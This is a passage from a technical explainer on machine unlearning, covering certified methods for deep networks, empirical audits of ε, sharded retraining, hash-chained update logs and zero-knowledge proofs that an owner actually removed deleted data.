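The loss of a deep network is not convex and has many minima, so there may be no single retrained model to approach, and the same update can push two networks apart. If each update could widen the gap between them by 1%, the bound on that gap would be about 21,000 times larger after 1,000 updates, and the noise needed to hide the gap would ruin the model. Optimisers that use past gradients also break the passive algorithm's condition that each new model depend only on the previous model and the newest data.

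*Machine Unlearning for Streaming Forgetting* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) bounds the total performance gap between its method and retraining over a series of deletions, without assuming convexity. The bound is of order $\sqrt{T} + V_T$, where $V_T$ measures how much the best model changes over $T$ rounds. It is useful for predicting accuracy, but it is not an $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ guarantee, and one person's record could still be detectable even if the average gap is small.

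A few certified methods work for deep networks. Model clipping keeps the weights within a fixed distance of the origin while adding noise at every step, then fine-tunes on the retained data. Rewind-to-delete returns to an earlier checkpoint, trains from there on the retained data and adds noise at the end. Its proof covers training that uses the whole dataset at every step, not small batches.

### Auditing ε

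Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, test such guarantees by looking for evidence that $\varepsilon$ must be larger than claimed. In each run, they randomly choose half of a set of candidate batches, train a model on them and the retained data, and then unlearn them. The auditor sees only the unlearned model, the starting weights and the order of the batches, and guesses which candidates were used in training. After perfect unlearning, these guesses would be no better than chance.

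With two candidate batches, the calculation is short. Under a guarantee with $\delta = 0$, each of the two possible unlearned models is within $\varepsilon$ of the same retrained model, so they are within $2\varepsilon$ of each other. The auditor can then be right with probability at most

$$\frac{e^{2\varepsilon}}{e^{2\varepsilon} + 1}$$

If an auditor is right 90% of the time, then $2\varepsilon \ge \ln 9$, so $\varepsilon$ is at least about 1.1. With more batches, the formula counts how many selections would match a guess equally well. The auditor may skip batches they are unsure about, and the final bound allows for sampling error at 95% confidence.

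The team tested image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100 and a small language model trained on Shakespeare's plays. The table gives the lower bounds on $\varepsilon$ for three methods. The forget set was either a random selection of images or came largely from different classes than the retained images.

| Method | CIFAR-100, random images | CIFAR-100, different classes | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
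| Hessian-based | 142.5 | 10 | 4.18 |
| Fine-tuning on retained data | 81.5 | 84 | 16.06 |
| Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning | 79.5 | 86 | 0.17 |

For a method that alternates between ascent and ordinary training, the bounds on CIFAR-100 with different classes ranged from 0 to 66, depending on how often it took an ascent step. For model clipping, which two of the authors had helped design, the bound was close to zero at every setting, including those with a guaranteed $\varepsilon$ of 100,000. Rewind-to-delete had somewhat higher bounds, but none contradicted its guarantee.

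The proof for the Hessian-based method assumes a convex loss. A deep network's loss is not convex, so the method's bound of 142.5 on one is consistent with the proof, but it shows that the certificate means little when the assumption fails.

A bound of 80 applies to the whole forget set at once, not to each image. In each run, the auditor made guesses about 3,000 of 4,500 images. By the paper's formula, guessing correctly on 66% of those 3,000 is enough for a bound near 80. The heuristic methods clearly fall short of retraining, though the evidence about any one image may be weak.

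The near-zero bounds are consistent with the guarantees but don't prove them, since a weak attack also gives a low bound. For example, gradient ascent has no guarantee, yet its bound on Shakespeare was only 0.17.

The tests of model clipping used six batches of 750 images and 100 runs, so even an auditor who identified every batch correctly in every run could have shown only that $\varepsilon$ was at least about 3.2. These tests could not have produced a bound of 80, so part of the gap between certified and heuristic methods comes from the different test settings. The team chose large batches because certified methods limit the influence of small ones, but the auditor still did no better than chance.

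In tests on simple convex problems, where the auditor could examine the weights directly, the bounds came closer to the guarantees. For one mechanism with a guaranteed $\varepsilon$ of 10, the bound was about 2.5.

The main audit also assumes that $\delta$ is 0. Going through the retrained model multiplies a small $\delta$ by $1 + e^{\varepsilon}$, which is about 22,000 when $\varepsilon$ is 10. But certified methods that add normally distributed noise generally need a $\delta$ above 0, which permits rare outcomes that the audit does not. A high bound from this audit would therefore not strictly refute their guarantee.

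The audit takes about 1,100 runs of training and unlearning for each setting of model clipping. It tests an algorithm under laboratory conditions and can't show what an owner did to a particular release.

### Retraining in shards

Evidence about what the owner did has to come from the training process itself. This evidence is easiest to get with sharded training, which confines each record's influence to one sub-model. If the training logs show that the affected sub-model restarted from a checkpoint saved before the deleted record was added, and that no other part of the system trained on that record, nothing of it can remain.

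The savings shrink as requests accumulate. With $K$ equal shards and $d$ deletions at random, the expected share of shards to retrain is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)^d$$

With 20 shards, one deletion affects 5% of them, 20 deletions affect 64%, and 100 affect over 99%. More shards would lower these percentages, but each sub-model would then learn from less data, which usually makes it less accurate.

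Sharding also depends on deletion requests being independent of the published models. Suppose an owner assigns records at random to two shards, and someone infers the assignment from the published models and has every record in one shard deleted. All remaining records are now in the same shard, which would rarely happen if the owner assigned them again at random. The resulting models no longer have the same distribution as retrained ones, even though the owner followed the procedure exactly.

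### Tamper-evident logs

For models that an owner keeps fine-tuning, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AuditableLLM*, propose a log of every update and deletion. It uses a hash function, $H$, which turns any file into a short code that changes completely if the file changes at all. For each update, the owner records a description $\mu_t$, the time $s_t$ and the hash of the change in weights $\Delta\theta_t$. A new code then links these to the previous entry:

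$$h_t = H\big(h_{t-1} \,\|\, H(\mu_t \,\|\, H(\Delta\theta_t) \,\|\, s_t)\big)$$

The symbol $\|$ means joining the pieces end to end. Changing an old entry changes its code, which then no longer matches the entries after it.

The team tested the log while fine-tuning a 1-billion-weight Llama model to predict film ratings, training only a small set of added weights. Over 1,000 steps, logging increased training time by 5.7%, from 59.6 to 63.0 seconds. The log took up 0.61 megabytes, and checking it took about 0.04 seconds. Accuracy was 55.2% with the log and 55.4% without it. Hashing accounted for 97% of the added time, so the overhead would probably be larger for an owner who updates all the weights.

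The team deleted log entries, reordered them or corrupted their hashes, 20 times each, and the check detected the tampering every time. However, an owner could change an entry and then recompute every later code, which would produce a consistent log. An auditor would notice only by comparing the log with a code saved earlier, so the owner should regularly send the latest code to the auditor or a time-stamping service.

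Li and colleagues assume that the owner carries out the updates honestly and may only try to alter the records later. The log cannot be used to detect an owner who trains a model in secret and then invents a complete history for it.

### Proofs of execution

Cryptographic proofs can offer stronger evidence. A zero-knowledge proof lets an auditor check that a computation was correct without seeing the data or weights behind it. In *zkUnlearner* (2025), the owner retrains without the deleted records and produces a proof that each training step followed the agreed rule. Li and colleagues note that such proofs still require a lot of computation and work only for fairly restricted models. A proof also covers only the data the owner declared. If a copy of a deleted record remains under a different name, the owner can retrain on it and still produce a valid proof.

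*ZK-APEX* (2025) applies zero-knowledge proofs to approximate unlearning. A flawless proof can show that the owner ran the method correctly, but not that the method removes all influence of the deleted data.

In their own experiments, for example, Li and colleagues unlearned 10% of the film ratings with an approximate method and logged every step. A membership test on the deleted ratings had an AUC of 0.66 before the deletion and 0.54 after exact retraining. After the logged unlearning it was 0.59, the same as without the log. The log was complete and passed every check, but the unlearning achieved only a little over half of the reduction in AUC that retraining did.
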